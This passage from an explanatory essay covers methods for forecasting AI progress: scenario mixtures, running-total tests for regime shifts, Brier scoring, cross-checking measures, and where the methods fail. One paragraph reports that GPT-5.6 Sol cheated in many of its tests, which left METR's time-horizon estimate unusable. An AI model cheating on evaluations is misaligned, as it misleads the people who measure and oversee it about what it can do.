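It is better to describe each scenario separately and then combine them. Suppose each trend, if it continues, has an 80% chance of predicting the result to within a factor of 1.5. The slower trend then gives a range of 12 to 27 hours, and the faster one gives a range of 41 to 92 hours. If the two trends are weighted equally, the result has about a 40% chance of falling in each range. A forecaster who instead makes a single estimate between the two trends, and allows the same factor of 1.5, would be 80% sure of a result between 22 and 50 hours, even though the combined forecast gives that range only a 26% chance.

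A forecast midway between the two trends works well when actual growth also falls near the middle. If growth followed the faster trend for half of the 13 months and the slower one for the rest, the horizon would reach 33 hours. A forecaster who thinks this likely can add it to the mixture as a third scenario.

Mixing scenarios also makes the forecast easier to revise, because new evidence changes only their weights. After February's result, the weight on the faster trend rises from 50% to 57%. This raises the combined chance of more than 40 hours only from 46% to 52%, even though the model caused a good deal of excitement.

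### Testing for a change of pace

Small surprises that all point the same way can add up to strong evidence of a regime shift, a lasting change in the process behind a trend. Quality inspectors in factories have long used a running total to detect such changes. After each result,

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + surprise − 0.5)

The surprise is how many standard deviations a result falls above the old trend. Subtracting 0.5 from each surprise stops ordinary scatter from building up, and a common rule is to raise the alarm when the running total passes 4.

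The first reasoning models can serve as a test. Epoch AI's trend for older models has a standard deviation of roughly 3.3 points on its index. OpenAI's o1-mini was about four points above that trend in September 2024, which would have brought the total to 0.7. In December, o1 would have raised it to about 2.8. The alarm would have sounded by April 2025 at the latest, when o3 took the total past 5. Epoch fitted the trend later, so nobody could have run exactly this test at the time, but it gives a fair idea of the delay, which is about seven months from the first reasoning model.

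A lower threshold would have caught the change sooner but produced more false alarms. Knowing that reasoning models were a new type of model would have helped more.

Another common test fits one straight line to all the data, then two lines that meet at a possible break, and checks whether the second fit improves on the first by more than chance would explain. It misleads people who choose the date of the break after looking at the chart, because some date nearly always looks special. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software industry, uses a safer check, which fits a trend only to models released before a chosen date and compares the projection with later models. According to the paper, even this can't validate the future path.

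A change in the pace of AI progress can be hard to recognize while it is happening, as recent estimates of AI's hacking ability show. In November 2025, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, at 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that faster trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. A forecaster in this case can put some weight on both possibilities and wait for the next few models.

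### Keeping score

A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If someone believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

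which is lowest when p equals q. Without the squares, honesty wouldn't pay. A person who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

Cotra's range contains three probabilities: 80% for a horizon above 15 hours, 50% for above 24, and 20% for above 40. METR's November estimate is already above 24 hours, so the remaining question is whether the year ends above 40. If it does, the average Brier score is

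(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.8²) / 3 = 0.31

The table compares this with the trends, again allowing each an 80% chance of being right to within a factor of 1.5.

| January forecast | Chance of more than 15, 24 and 40 hours | Score if the year ends above 40 hours | Score if it ends between 24 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 80%, 50%, 20% | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Slower trend | 72%, 19%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Faster trend | 100%, 100%, 91% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
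| Equal mixture | 86%, 59%, 46% | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Cotra's forecast will do better or worse than that, depending on whether the year ends above or below 40 hours. The mixture beats 0.25 in either case, though it is never the best of the four.

Judging a forecaster's calibration takes dozens of forecasts, because even someone whose 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated has a one-in-eight chance of being right six times or fewer out of ten. This is a good reason to make many small forecasts about coming releases as well as a few large ones about 2030.

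Forecasters can also use scoring rules to choose between methods. Fithian and Nguyen used them to check METR's original method, which let success fall off with task length at a different rate for each AI. A simpler version with one rate for all AIs did better on 11 of 12 measures. The separate rates had mostly fitted noise, and anyone who adds bends to a trend line by eye risks doing the same.

### Using several measures

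No single number covers everything people mean by AI progress, so a careful forecaster follows several. Benchmarks measure what models can do on well-defined tasks. Field trials, such as METR's experiments with programmers, test whether people get more done with AI. Adoption figures show how many people use the tools, and revenue shows how much they pay for them.

These measures often move at different speeds. Revenue at the leading companies has grown more slowly than time horizons. Horizons on real work inside OpenAI were far shorter than Naam's benchmark-based estimates, and Faisal writes that OpenAI admits a similar gap in its own data. Averaging such figures would hide the difference. Anyone predicting the effect on research should forecast the internal figure separately, with its own trend and range.

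Other measures are especially useful when one breaks down. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in many of its tests, and METR's (2026) estimate of its time horizon depended on how those attempts were scored. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable and relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

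Two methods that agree may both be wrong in the same way. Technology forecasters often use Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, or Wright's law, in which they fall as total production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them on past data and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Likewise, two AI benchmarks that both reward programming skill are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

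### Evidence that the methods help

The best evidence on training comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of these tournaments, in which randomly chosen volunteers received less than an hour of training in how to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Their Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. The improvement, from 0.20 to about 0.18, is modest in absolute terms, but large for so little training. The questions were about world politics, so the trial doesn't show how much the same training would help people forecast AI progress.

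Simple rules can do well too, as the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity showed. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 test forecasts show that a simple method can also give a fair estimate of its own errors, which is more useful for planning.

Forecasting bots now follow parts of this routine on a large scale. By July 2026 they had roughly matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes a growing number of benchmarks for these bots and reports that the forecasting site Metaculus has surveyed bot builders and recorded which strategies produced the best bots. A bot can give an ordinary reader a cheap second opinion before a release. However, the test covers many subjects, so doing well on it doesn't guarantee accuracy about AI, a subject on which superforecasters themselves did poorly.

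### Where the methods fail

The procedure stops working once its measure saturates. Researchers can sometimes extend a saturated benchmark by comparing new models with older ones, but only if the models were released close together. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges to compare models in pairs and predict the abilities of models from early 2026. On science tasks, the average squared error was 0.25 when the older models came from late 2025, 0.47 when they came from early 2025, and 10.39 when they came from 2023.

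A change in the underlying process does more damage to a forecast, because the range comes from the same history as the trend. The forecast errors Farmer and Lafond measured include past breaks in many technologies, so they give some protection against ordinary breaks, but not against a change with no precedent in the data. If AI began to do most AI research, for example, forecasts based on human-led progress could be wrong by far more than the formula allows.

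The methods also do not cover effects that nobody measures. Human working time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but Fithian and Nguyen cite studies that found the link was weak on video tasks and across a broad range of other economically relevant work. In those areas a time horizon may have little meaning. Judgement is even harder to track, because researchers disagree about what would count as a correct answer. A forecaster with an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores can still have no tested basis for predicting how AI will change a hospital or a school.
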